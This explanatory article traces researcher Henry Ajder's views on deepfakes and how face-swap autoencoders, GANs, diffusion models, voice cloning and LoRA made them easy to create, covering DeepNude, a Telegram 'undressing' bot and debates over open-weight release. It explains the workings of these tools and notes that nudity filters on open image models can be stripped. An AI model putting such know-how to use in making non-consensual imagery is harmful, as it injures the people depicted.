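# Henry Ajder on how generative AI made deepfakes easy to create

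## Who Henry Ajder is and how the tools work

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Henry Ajder, a British researcher, adviser and broadcaster, has tracked deepfakes since 2018 and was lead author of the first broad count of them, in 2019. Since then the tools have changed from face-swapping software that needed skill and a strong graphics processor to phone apps, image generators that work from a typed description, and services that copy a voice. Ajder gave his view of the threat at each stage. In TechInformed's *Evidence that deepfakes will swing vote is still lacking* (2024), he recalled that a Reddit user coined the term "deepfake" in 2017 for non-consensual pornography alone. People later extended it to lip-synchronised video, AI-generated images and cloned voices.

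Ajder studied philosophy at Warwick and then at Cambridge, where he took a master's degree. According to Champions Speakers Agency, which offers him as a speaker, he held a research post at the innovation foundation Nesta in 2018 and worked in 2019 at Deeptrace, a Dutch start-up later renamed Sensity. He founded a consultancy, Latent Space Advisory, in 2020. In 2022 he presented *The Future Will Be Synthesised*, a BBC radio series on deepfakes and synthetic media, the broader term for anything AI generates or alters, harmful or not. He is a senior research associate at Jesus College's Intellectual Forum, according to his University of Cambridge profile. He also co-leads the university's programme on generative AI in business, according to his World Economic Forum page.

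Some of these jobs are relevant to judging his views. Deeptrace was building what Science Media Hub's *Scientist* profile calls an "anti-virus for deepfakes", and a company that sells detection gains when customers think the threat is large. Ajder has also worked with companies that do better if the public regards synthetic media as normal and manageable. According to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Henry Ajder* interview, he was head of policy at Metaphysic, the company behind a viral series of Tom Cruise deepfakes, and sits on an advisory council for Meta's Reality Labs. His other clients include Adobe and, according to SXSW London's *Henry Ajder* page, the synthetic-video company Synthesia. These interests conflict, so they give no simple reason to assume that he overstates or understates the threat. They matter most when a claim about the size of the threat relies on Deeptrace's own figures,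 or when he distinguishes harmful uses from legitimate ones.

### The early face swap

The technique that gave deepfakes their name appeared in autumn 2017 as a script for replacing faces in pornographic videos. No academic publication had described it before *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) explained how it worked.

It is based on the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. In the version that Afchar and colleagues described, the encoder reduces the 12,288 values in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels to 1,024. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt picture is as close as possible to the original.

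A face swap needs two people, and the script trained one autoencoder for each, with a twist: the two shared a single encoder but kept separate decoders. Because the shared encoder has to serve both faces, it comes to represent what varies in both, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder supplies the fixed features of one person. Once training ends, the operator passes a frame of the target video through the shared encoder and then through the *other* person's decoder. In the notation of Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, with $s$ for the person whose face goes in and $t$ for the video that receives it:

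$$x_{s \to t} = D_s(E(x_t))$$

The output has the identity of the source face $s$ and the expression of the target face $t$. It tended to be blurry because a code of 1,024 numbers cannot hold fine detail. A longer code made the output sharper but kept more of the target's features, so the result began to look like the face it was meant to replace.

All this took a lot of work, which the UK government's *Snapshot Paper* (2019) on deepfakes divides into three stages. The user first gathered many pictures of both people, ideally with similar head shapes, then trained the networks, and finally fitted each synthetic face back into its frame at the right angle. This last stage was the hardest. Sound had to be handled separately, usually with a voice impersonator.

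The training also had to start afresh for every pair of faces. Afchar and colleagues put it at several days on conventional processors. Two years later it took about a day on one graphics processor (GPU), according to Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020). *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* describes their Facebook project, which produced over 100,000 face-swapped clips of consenting actors. Even at that speed, training all of the more than 360,000 possible pairs from an initial group of 857 people would have taken almost 1,000 GPU-years. The team trained 6,683 pairs instead, which took 18 GPU-years.

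Observers disagreed about how high this barrier was. The *Snapshot Paper* said high-quality deepfakes still required specialist skills and professional software. Nine months later, Dolhansky and colleagues thought an ordinary person could already make a convincing swap with simple hardware. Part of the disagreement comes from what each had in mind, since a finished video of a politician with matching sound is much harder to make than a plausible face.

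### Generative adversarial networks

Many accounts trace deepfakes to the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which simplifies the history of face swaps. In *Deepfake Defences* (2024), Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, lists GANs first among the origins of deepfakes, alongside variational autoencoders. Dolhansky and colleagues attributed most deepfake videos to the paired autoencoder, and used it for most of their own clips so that the collection would resemble what was circulating. They gave no count, but their judgement fits the technical history. Li and colleagues describe the GAN as a later addition to the original design, which made the results more realistic. The *Snapshot Paper* describes a different use of GANs, generating faces of people who do not exist.

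A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the objective in its standard form:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

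Training adjusts $D$ to raise $V$ and $G$ to lower it. If $D$ gives every real image a 1 and every generated image a 0, $V$ reaches its maximum of zero. If the generated images match the real ones so well that the best $D$ can do is give every image a ½, $V$ falls to $-2\log 2$, or about −1.39. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that this second state is the game's optimum. After training, the operator discards the discriminator and keeps the generator.

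GANs were hard to train. At the start, the generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty. The formula then gives $G$ almost no indication of how to improve, so practitioners train $G$ with a different objective. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof of convergence assumes $D$ and $G$ can change their functions directly. The proof does not cover real networks, because training changes only their parameters. Training a GAN therefore required a large set of images, powerful hardware and enough experience to keep the two networks in balance.

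Someone using a finished GAN needed much less. In one family of face-swap methods that Li and colleagues review, a pretrained face-recognition network converts a photograph into a list of numbers that captures identity, and the generator uses that list to redraw the target. The user can then swap in a new face by supplying a new photograph, without further training. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) mentions methods that swap any two faces without retraining, and commercial apps that had made face swapping available to people with no technical knowledge.

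### Diffusion models

The image generators that spread in 2022 mostly use diffusion. Training begins by ruining pictures. Starting from a real image $x_0$, each step shrinks the picture slightly and adds a little random noise, in an amount set by $\beta_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Sums of Gaussian noise are themselves Gaussian, so the steps collapse into one formula that jumps straight to any level of damage:

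$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for instance, the picture enters at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. By the last step almost nothing of the picture survives. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ then receives the damaged image and the step number, and training pushes it to predict the noise that went in:

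$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

This training uses one network, which reduces its error against a known right answer, so it is far steadier than training a GAN, where two networks compete. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) explains that the simplified loss also gives less weight to images with very little noise, so training focuses more on noisier images, which are harder to denoise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it.

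Text comes in as an extra input. A separate network encodes the prompt as a set of numbers $c$, and the noise predictor becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. A mechanism called cross-attention computes how strongly each element of the prompt should influence each region of the emerging image. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes it as a soft alignment between the prompt and the image. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* had already used written descriptions to steer a GAN in 2016. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) improved on this by building cross-attention into the network and running the diffusion on a compressed version of the image, which sharply cut the computing needed.

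The user now only has to write a sentence. If the model was trained on many captioned photographs of a celebrity, including the celebrity's name in the prompt may be enough to produce a likeness. The training data usually doesn't include a private person's face, so producing a likeness then requires either adding a photograph to the input or training the model further.

### Voice cloning

Voice cloning follows the same logic as the one-photograph face swap. Developers train one network, a speaker encoder, on recordings of many people until clips of the same speaker produce similar lists of numbers and clips of different speakers produce different ones. They train a second network to turn text into speech in whatever voice such a list specifies. For a new voice, the first network converts a sample recording into its list of numbers, and that list steers the second:

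$$\text{speech} = G(\text{text},\, E(\text{sample}))$$

*The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) explains that a trained network can adapt to new material if its inner layers receive information about a fresh example, as here, or if it is trained for a few more rounds on a handful of samples.

In 2019, speech synthesis was still so immature that video fakes relied on impersonators for the voices. By 2024, according to Ofcom, some audio models needed only a few seconds of a person's speech to clone their voice. The user supplies a recording and a script. Ofcom also cites one safety technology firm's estimate that the price of a cloned voice fell from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. The exact figures come from that firm alone, but the price clearly fell.

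### Who does the training

With the paired autoencoder, users had to collect data, run the training and judge when it had gone wrong for each new swap. The developer of a large pretrained model does that work once for all later users, who draw on the skill built into the model by supplying a prompt, a photograph or a voice sample.

In its comparison of the two generations of tools, Ofcom rates the older ones as technically complex and the newer ones as needing limited skill. Its entries for cost barely differ, since free versions existed in both periods. A lack of time and skill, rather than money, usually kept ordinary people from making face swaps in 2018.

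### Open weights and low-rank adaptation

Developers can keep a trained model on their own servers, where they can screen prompts, block outputs and close accounts. Or they can publish its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Such a model is open-weight, though many reports call it open source. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) released the code and weights of a Stable Diffusion model, citing open research and transparency. The drawback is that users download the safeguards along with the model, and Ofcom notes that they can often remove protections such as nudity filters with little effort.

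Alteration became much cheaper with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced for language models in 2021. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid $W$ of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Conventional fine-tuning adjusts all million of them. LoRA leaves $W$ untouched and adds a correction, the product of a tall thin grid and a short wide one:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has four columns and $A$ four rows, the correction contains 8,000 numbers, under one per cent of the original. The result is a small file that can add a drawing style, an object or a particular face to what the base model can generate. One person can make the file with some example pictures and modest hardware, and everyone who downloads it afterwards only needs to type prompts.

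Withholding a technique offers limited protection once a capable open model exists. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google researchers declined to release the code for a style-cloning method because it could be used to deceive people. Within eleven days, one person had rebuilt the method for Stable Diffusion and published it.

### What "democratisation" means

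Developers and critics both call this spread of ability democratisation, a word that Seger and colleagues show has several meanings. Democratising *use* makes a tool easy for many people to operate. Democratising *development* lets more people build and modify the systems, as open weights usually do. A third sense concerns who shares in the profits, and a fourth, *governance*, concerns who gets a say in how AI is built, released and restricted. These can conflict. For example, a public with a real say in governance might vote to restrict a tool, which would make its use less democratic. When people mean only that a tool is widely available, Seger and colleagues would rather they said "broad accessibility", which doesn't suggest that the result is good.

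Ajder is mainly concerned with how the tools are used. The title of one of his interviews with Science Media Hub calls for making "finding and accessing these tools as difficult as possible", and his World Economic Forum page refers to a framework that treats misuse as a "perverse customer journey" and looks for the points where intervention works best. He calls such obstacles friction. Open weights make this harder, because a release that lets more people develop the tools also lets more people use them, and nobody can recall the files. Friction then has to come from the services around the model, such as search engines, app stores and payment companies.

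## 2018 to 2021: from specialist face swaps to phone apps

Deeptrace first counted deepfake videos online in December 2018 and found 7,964. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported that the count had risen to 14,678 by the following summer, and that 96% of the videos were pornographic. Every pornographic video in the analysis showed a woman. Videos on four of the largest deepfake pornography sites had drawn more than 134 million views. Ajder later told Science Media Hub that before this study no one really knew what the deepfake landscape looked like.

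### How the count worked

The team gathered its figures in June and July 2019. They searched the ten most visited pornography sites for "deepfake" and got 802 results. They also used Google and links on forums to find nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which held 13,254 videos. On YouTube, they looked only at channels that mainly publish deepfakes and checked each video by hand, because a keyword search also brings up videos *about* deepfakes.

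The two pornographic groups contain 14,056 videos, or 95.8% of the total, leaving 622 of other kinds. Nine websites held 90% of the videos the team counted, so missing one large site could have changed the result considerably. The 96% figure also depends on where the team looked, because the search didn't cover ordinary YouTube channels, where someone might post a harmless face swap.

The growth since December works out as follows:

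$$\frac{14{,}678}{7{,}964} \approx 1.84, \qquad T_{\text{double}} = 7 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.84} \approx 8 \text{ months}$$

The report rounded the increase up to "almost 100%", while CNN (2019) gave the exact figure, 84%. According to Quartz, Deeptrace used roughly the same sources for both counts, so comparing them is reasonable. But two counts are not enough to show whether growth is exponential. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, told CNN that the growth was significant but not yet exponential.

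A later count suggests that growth then sped up. By June 2020 the company had found 49,081 videos, The Hindu reported. The total would have been about 38,000 if it had kept doubling every eight months, or about 25,000 if it had kept rising by about 960 videos a month. The comparison holds only if the company searched no more widely in 2020 than in 2019, because finding new sites raises the count even when nobody makes more videos.

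### What the count could miss or inflate

Ajder acknowledged some of the gaps in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. He said the team had largely skipped the dark web, where deepfakes are very hard to search for. The team had also hardly looked beyond English-language sites, although South Korean singers made up a quarter of the people in the pornographic videos. It could easily miss videos not labelled as deepfakes, and had no access to privately shared ones.

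Other choices may have inflated the total. Two of the nine dedicated sites carried some videos that may not have involved AI, and the team counted them. On the mainstream pornography sites, they accepted the search results without filtering them. They also don't describe removing copies of the same video posted on several sites. Apart from duplicates, the omissions probably outweigh these errors, so 14,678 is a reasonable minimum for public, labelled videos. Two outside researchers, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, told IEEE Spectrum that a university, rather than private companies, should lead the next count and submit it to peer review.

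The method would also have exaggerated celebrities' share of the victims, though they probably were the main targets on these sites. The team looked up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database that can identify well-known people, and found that 99% of those in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. A private individual would have been much harder to identify this way because she was unlikely to have a Wikidata entry.

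### Three ways to get a deepfake in 2019

Ajder and his co-authors used the word "commodification" for the way deepfake tools were becoming ready-made products and paid services. They described three kinds:

| Kind of tool | How it worked | Barrier or price |
|---|---|---|
| Computer apps | The user downloaded and ran the software | Many required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor |
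| Service portals | The customer uploaded pictures to a website and received a finished video | 250 photos and two days at one portal; prices from $2.99 a video |
| Marketplace services | Individual creators advertised on forums and freelance sites | $30 for a face swap; $10 per 50 words of cloned speech |

A person with no skill could therefore already buy a face swap for a few dollars. Finding enough pictures was harder. Anyone could collect 250 photos of a film star, but few people could find that many of a colleague or neighbour. Speech cost far more. At the advertised rate, a two-minute script of 300 words came to $60.

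That December, Ajder told Ignatidou (2019), in *A scientist's opinion*, that much of the software was free but still took skill to use well, which was why people paid others to do it. He called voice cloning "far less accessible" than face swapping. He told Croft (2019), in *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket*, that "truly indistinguishable" deepfakes had not yet arrived on a large scale, but were coming.

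The report supported that forecast indirectly, with a count of research papers that mentioned GANs, which rose from three in 2014 to an estimated 1,207 for 2019. Yet most amateur deepfakes ran on versions of the original Reddit code, according to IEEE Spectrum, and that code began as a paired autoencoder rather than a GAN. The growth in GAN research showed that better methods were coming, but it showed little about the software people were using.

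### DeepNude and the problem of recall

DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, removed most of these barriers at once. It needed one photo and took 30 seconds. Its creators launched it for Windows and Linux on 23 June 2019. The free version put a large watermark across the image, while the $50 version left only a small "fake" label. Four days later, the technology site Motherboard published a critical article. The resulting traffic overwhelmed the servers, and the creators withdrew the app, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude".

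By then people had copies, and some repackaged the software and shared it through code repositories and torrent sites. Two new websites offered what they called an improved version, for $1 a photo or $20 a month. On 19 July the creators sold the original for $30,000 to an anonymous buyer. Ajder and colleagues concluded that the creators had lost control of the app as soon as anyone could download it. Their figure of 545,162 visits to the app's website in June may be too high, because it came from the sales listing, and a seller has reason to make a product look popular.

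### Fraud and politics

Cases outside pornography were much less certain. In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a Hungarian supplier after a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the caller had used a synthetic voice. Nobody released a recording, and the callers remained unidentified. Ajder and his co-authors wrote that there was no concrete evidence of voice cloning. He repeated this to Ignatidou and predicted that such attacks would become more common as tools improved. The report's conclusions nevertheless present deepfakes as already giving criminals new ways to commit fraud.

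In the two main political cases, people called a video a deepfake, but experts found no sign of manipulation in either one. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd, and some opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong. The government said Bongo had had a stroke. In Malaysia, a minister and his supporters dismissed a compromising video as a deepfake.

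These cases support the report's narrower claim that once people know deepfakes exist, they can cast doubt on real footage. Ajder still held this view in October 2021, when he told Jezebel that he knew of no significant case in which a realistic fake video had served as a political "smoking gun". He said the larger effect so far was the "liar's dividend", the benefit people gain from dismissing real evidence as fake. He was frustrated that politicians treated the hypothetical dangers of political deepfakes as more urgent than the abuse of women that was already happening.

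### The Telegram bot

In 2020 Ajder found that DeepNude had reappeared in a form far easier to use. In *Automating Image Abuse*, Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) described a bot, an automated account on the messaging app Telegram, that returned a fake nude when a user sent it a photo of a woman. It probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude. The operator's servers processed the photos, so users needed only a phone. The service was free, but users could pay about $1.50 for credits to remove watermarks and skip the queue.

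The bot had launched on 11 July 2019, less than two weeks after DeepNude's website closed. Deeptrace was then collecting data for its first report and searched Telegram for creator communities, but the report does not mention the bot. A year later, the bot's main channel had 45,615 members. Some users had posted pictures that appeared to show girls under 18.

By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared 104,852 of the bot's images. The report's summary gives this figure as "approximately 104,852 women", and MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to "undress" underage girls* (2020) repeated the claim as at least 100,000 women. The number of women could be lower, because several images may show the same person, or higher, because an unknown number of victims appear only in images that users kept or sent privately.

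The targets were also different. In a poll on the bot's main channel, 70% of respondents said they used it on private individuals and 16% on celebrities. The poll was informal and is weak evidence, but the researchers also looked through the shared images, most of which seemed to come from social media pages or private messages. These findings are the main published evidence for Ajder's statement to Science Media Hub in October 2021 that the primary targets had moved from celebrities to private individuals.

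The evidence better fits a new form of abuse developing alongside the old one. In the same company's 2020 count of videos, about 95% of the targets still worked in film, fashion, sport or the media, according to The Hindu. Face-swapped videos continued to show mainly famous women, while the bot made still images of women its users often knew. Ajder's explanation is still convincing, because a tool that needs only one photo works on anyone with a social media account.

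Ajder's larger figure is less well supported. He told The Japan Times (2021) that his research indicated millions of women had been targeted worldwide. The company's published counts were in the tens of thousands for videos and just over 100,000 for the bot's images. Private use might explain the difference, but no published count confirmed this.

### Apps on rails

Meanwhile, face swapping had become popular entertainment. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2019 the Chinese app ZAO put a user's face into famous film scenes within seconds, from a single portrait. Reface, a similar app, passed 100 million downloads in about two years. Wombo, which made a photo appear to sing, generated 100 million clips in its first two weeks, according to The Nation Thailand's *Anyone with an iPhone can now make deepfakes* (2021).

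If every Wombo clip counted as a deepfake, these numbers would make pornography a tiny share of the total by 2021. Ajder narrowed his claim accordingly. In 2019 he and his co-authors reported that pornography made up 96% of all deepfake videos online, whereas in October 2021 he said that image abuse made up 90 to 95% of *malicious* uses. Because the two percentages measure different things, their similarity doesn't show that the balance between harmful and harmless uses stayed the same.

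Most of the popular apps were "on rails", meaning the user supplied a face and the developer decided what could be done with it. Wombo, for example, offered only a selected set of songs, with movements recorded by actors. In March 2021 Ajder and the writer Nina Schick argued in WIRED that apps would go "off the rails" as users gained more control over what they could create.

Avatarify, downloaded more than six million times since that February, already let users control another person's face like a puppet, with no limits on what the face could appear to say. In a Washington Post column republished by The Nation Thailand, its creator, Ali Aliev, told Geoffrey Fowler that he had avoided restrictions because he was still looking for uses. Another app, with more than a million downloads, let users upload both the face and the video. The app stores presented it as harmless fun, but its advertisements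 on pornography sites promised deepfake porn "in a sec". Reporters for Vice's *A Popular Face Swap App Is Advertising Deepfakes on Porn Sites* paid the $10 monthly fee and confirmed that the app could make such a video within seconds from a single photo. When they tried the same with Reface, its filter blocked them.

An app could let users go beyond preset scenes and still prevent some abuse if its developer checked what they uploaded. Ajder credited companies for such filters, preset scenes and identity checks, but told The Japan Times that these measures did not always work.

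### The one-click site

Limiting users to preset scenes does not protect people if the developer chooses pornographic ones. In 2021 Ajder found a website that worked much like ZAO but with a library of pornographic videos, and he alerted the journalist Karen Hao. *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos* (Hao, 2021) described how a visitor uploaded a photo of a face, picked a video and saw a preview within seconds, then paid for the full version. Many results were obvious fakes, though some could fool a casual viewer. The site encouraged people to upload their own faces, but nothing stopped them from using someone else's.

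Ajder told Jezebel that he judged a new tool by how realistic its output was, how much material it needed, how easy it was to use and whom its users targeted. By those measures, this site's main advance was convenience. Its users needed only one photo and a few seconds, and did not have to supply a video, whereas in 2019 a customer of one service portal had to find 250 photos and wait two days.

The site closed to new users in August, after Hao's third attempt to contact its creator, and went offline the day after her article appeared. Ajder had already tried to get its hosting company to remove it. By the time Hao published, another site was trying to offer the same service.

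### Friction when tools keep coming back

In his October 2021 interview with Science Media Hub, Ajder compared malicious deepfake tools to Pandora's box because their code was widely available and another tool would appear whenever someone took one down. He opposed a general ban on the technology, because people often built harmful tools by adapting software with creative or commercial uses. Instead, he wanted to make misuse harder. He said app stores and platforms should remove malicious tools, internet providers could block known services, and prosecutors should have the laws and funding to pursue offenders.

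In 2019 Ajder told Ignatidou that existing laws, with some amendments, covered much of the harm. But in 2021 he told Jezebel that "we probably do need specific laws", preferably criminal ones, so that victims would not have to bring and pay for a case themselves.

Ajder meant friction to keep the tools away from people who would use one if they came across it but would not go looking. He never expected it to stop someone determined, so it can work even if removed tools return and every tool stays available somewhere.

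The record up to 2021 gives this idea mixed support. DeepNude's closure did not reduce the use of "undressing" tools for long. One successor site received 6.7 million visits in August 2021, Hao reported, about twelve times the number DeepNude's sellers had claimed for June 2019. Blocking Telegram had limits too. Russia was among the countries banning it when Ajder and colleagues studied the bot, yet 70% of users who answered a poll on location came from Russia or other former Soviet countries. The bot's creator told people in countries with bans to use a VPN, which hides a user's location. By 2024, according to Deccan Herald, WIRED had found at least 50 similar bots on Telegram.

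On the other hand, convenience and advertising clearly brought in users. The bot's operators promoted it on VK, Russia's largest social network, and a poll of the bot's members indicated that this had contributed significantly to its growth. Removing such ads would keep the tool away from people who had never searched for one, though the software would still exist. Publicity can also attract users, as it did when people rushed to DeepNude after Motherboard's article, and Ajder warned that awareness campaigns could have the same effect.

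Friction also had little chance to work because many companies that could have added it did not. Telegram never answered Ajder's request to remove the bot, which was still running when UnHerd wrote about it in October 2020. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation after the researchers published their findings, according to Sensity. Apple had no specific rules for deepfake apps. After Reuters asked Google about an app that advertised deepfake pornography on adult sites, Google took down the app's store page, then restored it about two weeks later with a Teen rating.

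## 2022 and 2023: text-to-image generators and voice cloning

Ajder's BBC radio series, *The Future Will Be Synthesised*, aired in May 2022, three months before anyone could download a powerful image generator for free. It began with sexual deepfakes and included an interview with a woman who had been a target. In a New Statesman review of the same title, Cunliffe thought Ajder had good reason to put pornography before politics, because it is harrowing to imagine the technology used against ourselves rather than world leaders. The order also matched Ajder's complaint in 2021 that politicians cared more about hypothetical political fakes than about existing abuse.

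In its description of another episode, on disinformation, the BBC noted that people had feared an election deepfake since 2018 and that these fears "have not yet come to pass". However, fakes of the Russian and Ukrainian presidents had appeared during the war in Ukraine, including one in which Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to give up. According to a summary by Metaphysic, Ajder's employer at the time, Sam Gregory of Witness told Ajder that the Zelensky fake was a best case because the Ukrainian authorities had warned people in advance, the fake was poor, and Zelensky could quickly deny it to an audience that trusted him. Gregory worried that such an easy success would make people complacent.

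The episode also covered a video, made with Synthesia's online service and shared mainly in Mali, in which an AI-generated news presenter said France had paid Malian parties to support its military presence. Synthesia's founder told Ajder that the company had banned the user 24 hours later and now moderated everything. It could do so because customers made their videos on its servers.

Ajder did not foresee how soon such tools would spread. "I don't think I was expecting us to have accelerated so quickly," he said of the series two years later, in The Creative Process' *How is AI Changing Our Perception of Reality, Creativity & Human Connection?*

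### Three ways to release an image generator

OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. According to *Text-to-image AI* (Farid, 2022), the model began with a few thousand users and blocked prompts involving nudity, hate, violence or identifiable people. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the first users. On 20 July OpenAI opened a test version to a million people, and it gradually relaxed some of the limits. Google had built a comparable model but declined to release it.

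Midjourney also kept its model on its own servers, offering some free images and selling subscriptions. Stability AI, a London start-up, instead made its Stable Diffusion model available to download on 22 August 2022. "They released the whole thing", Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. The model was a file of about 4.2 gigabytes that ran on any computer with a powerful enough graphics card. Other people could use it in a browser, including through Stability AI's own service, DreamStudio. DreamStudio later charged $10 for about 5,000 images, according to Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*.

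Installing the model took some technical confidence at first, but within a week Willison could point to a graphical interface, instructions for running the model on Apple computers, and a Photoshop plug-in that was still being developed. He was especially impressed by image-to-image generation, in which the user supplies a picture along with the prompt. The program adds noise to that picture instead of starting from pure noise, so the result keeps the original layout.

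This mattered for deepfakes because a prompt alone rarely produces the likeness of a private person. A related technique, inpainting, regenerates one marked area of a photo and leaves the rest, including the face, unchanged. In The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt* (2022), the AI artist Denis Shiryaev described using it to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. He deliberately broke the model's rules to warn the public, and said the software was much easier to use than the GAN-based DeepNude.

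The new software was probably not much easier to use than DeepNude, which already needed only one photo. The larger difference was that DeepNude's creators soon withdrew their single-purpose app, while a well-funded company was promoting Stable Diffusion, a general tool that people could misuse but also use for many other things.

In an interview with the European Science-Media Hub (2023), Ajder said DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could produce hyper-realistic pictures in seconds. He thought the change was as much about ordinary people having access to the tools as about better technology. A decade earlier, he said, Hollywood-style effects had taken a room full of experts, and now anyone with a gaming computer and the right tools could make them. Stable Diffusion fits that description, though he did not mention it. He does not appear to have compared GANs with diffusion models by name, in this period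 or later.

### The dispute over open release

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended openness mainly because it gives more people access. Speaking to Smith (2023) for *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*, he criticised OpenAI for shutting out users in Ukraine. He argued that if OpenAI were the only provider, a whole country under attack would have no access to these creative tools. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its technology in line with its mission, and that it was working to add more countries.

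Mostaque also expected people in India, Thailand and elsewhere to rely on open models rather than "gated" ones. He held users responsible for whether they used the technology ethically and legally. His company had a commercial interest in this position because it had raised $101 million and planned to give away the core model while charging businesses for tailored versions.

The Ukrainian example is a better argument for wide access than for unfiltered access, because a company could serve Ukraine and still refuse to make nudes of real people. But a company can cut off users of a hosted service, whereas it can't take back a file they have downloaded. Mostaque was offering that permanence, and his critics objected to it.

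Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers, argued that OpenAI had developed DALL-E 2 to be safe and that Stability AI had then made an open "copycat". They warned that people could use it to create, with almost no effort, sexual images of specific individuals for blackmail. Farid thought Stability AI had made the caution of Google and OpenAI "largely irrelevant", because the least careful developer sets the level of protection for everyone. He noted that OpenAI relaxed its limits on recognisable people shortly after Stable Diffusion came out. He also compared the release to publishing the recipe for a deadly virus, though he accepted that images pose no such direct threat.

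Farid overstated how much the other companies' choices had lost their effect. The timing suggests that competition influenced OpenAI but does not prove it. Some limits also remained. DALL-E 2 still did not allow images of public figures in April 2023, according to *'A real worry'*, an ABC News report from Good Morning America.

He was right that the release could not be undone. After some users made child abuse images with Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed the second version's ability to generate sexual content and children. When people complained of censorship, Mostaque pointed out that they could add these features back. In July 2023, the company released an update that again tried to limit objectionable content, but Common Sense Media warned that developers could easily remove the new protections or build on an older version.

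### Trump's arrest and the Pope's coat

Openly released models played little part in the fakes that made image generators famous in spring 2023. On 20 March Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make images of Donald Trump being arrested, which had not happened. Higgins said the images were AI-generated, but his posts still drew nearly five million views in two days, according to The Week's *Donald Trump, the Pope and the disruptive power of AI images*. Days later a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer coat, probably also made with Midjourney, passed 30 million views.

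Good Morning America reported that people had generated thousands of fake images of Trump by the day of his court hearing in April, but that only a dozen had spread widely on social media. The number of images people make is therefore a poor guide to how many the public sees.

The image of the Pope's coat worried Ajder because it seemed harmless. He told ABC News that people let their guard down when the stakes feel low, which makes them more susceptible to fakes. He added that people scroll past images "subconsciously" on social media, and that a picture can change how they see a person or the world even if they never examine it critically.

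The fake image of the Pope in a coat supports his first point, since The Week reported that it fooled even misinformation experts. His second point is plausible but harder to test. The view counts don't measure whether anyone thought differently of Trump or the Pope afterwards, and Ajder cited no experiment. He had also widened his idea of political harm. In 2021 he had looked for a realistic fake that served as a "smoking gun" and found no significant case, but he now thought an image could matter even if nobody treated it as evidence.

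Attentive viewers could still spot many of these fakes. Full Fact's *How to spot AI-generated images* listed extra fingers, garbled lettering and, in the Pope's case, a crucifix with half its chain missing. It also quoted Ajder's remark to the Washington Post that AI images had an "aesthetic sheen" because the software smoothed faces too much. Ajder was worried about people who keep scrolling and don't stop to look for such clues.

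### Friction on a server and on a home computer

Ajder told ABC News that the companies creating the technology should limit access by "creating friction for bad actors". The companies could, for example, ask for bank details or verify a user's identity through another account. He was now putting the responsibility on developers, whereas in 2021 he had looked mainly to the companies and prosecutors who deal with a harmful tool once it exists.

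When a developer offers its model as a hosted service, users need an account to reach it, so the developer can turn away anyone who refuses to provide a card or proof of identity. It can also screen prompts and images, keep records that link each image to an account, and change the rules for everyone at once. A payment check won't stop someone with a stolen card, but it may deter a person who fears being traced. Ajder claimed only that such steps might make misuse harder for some people.

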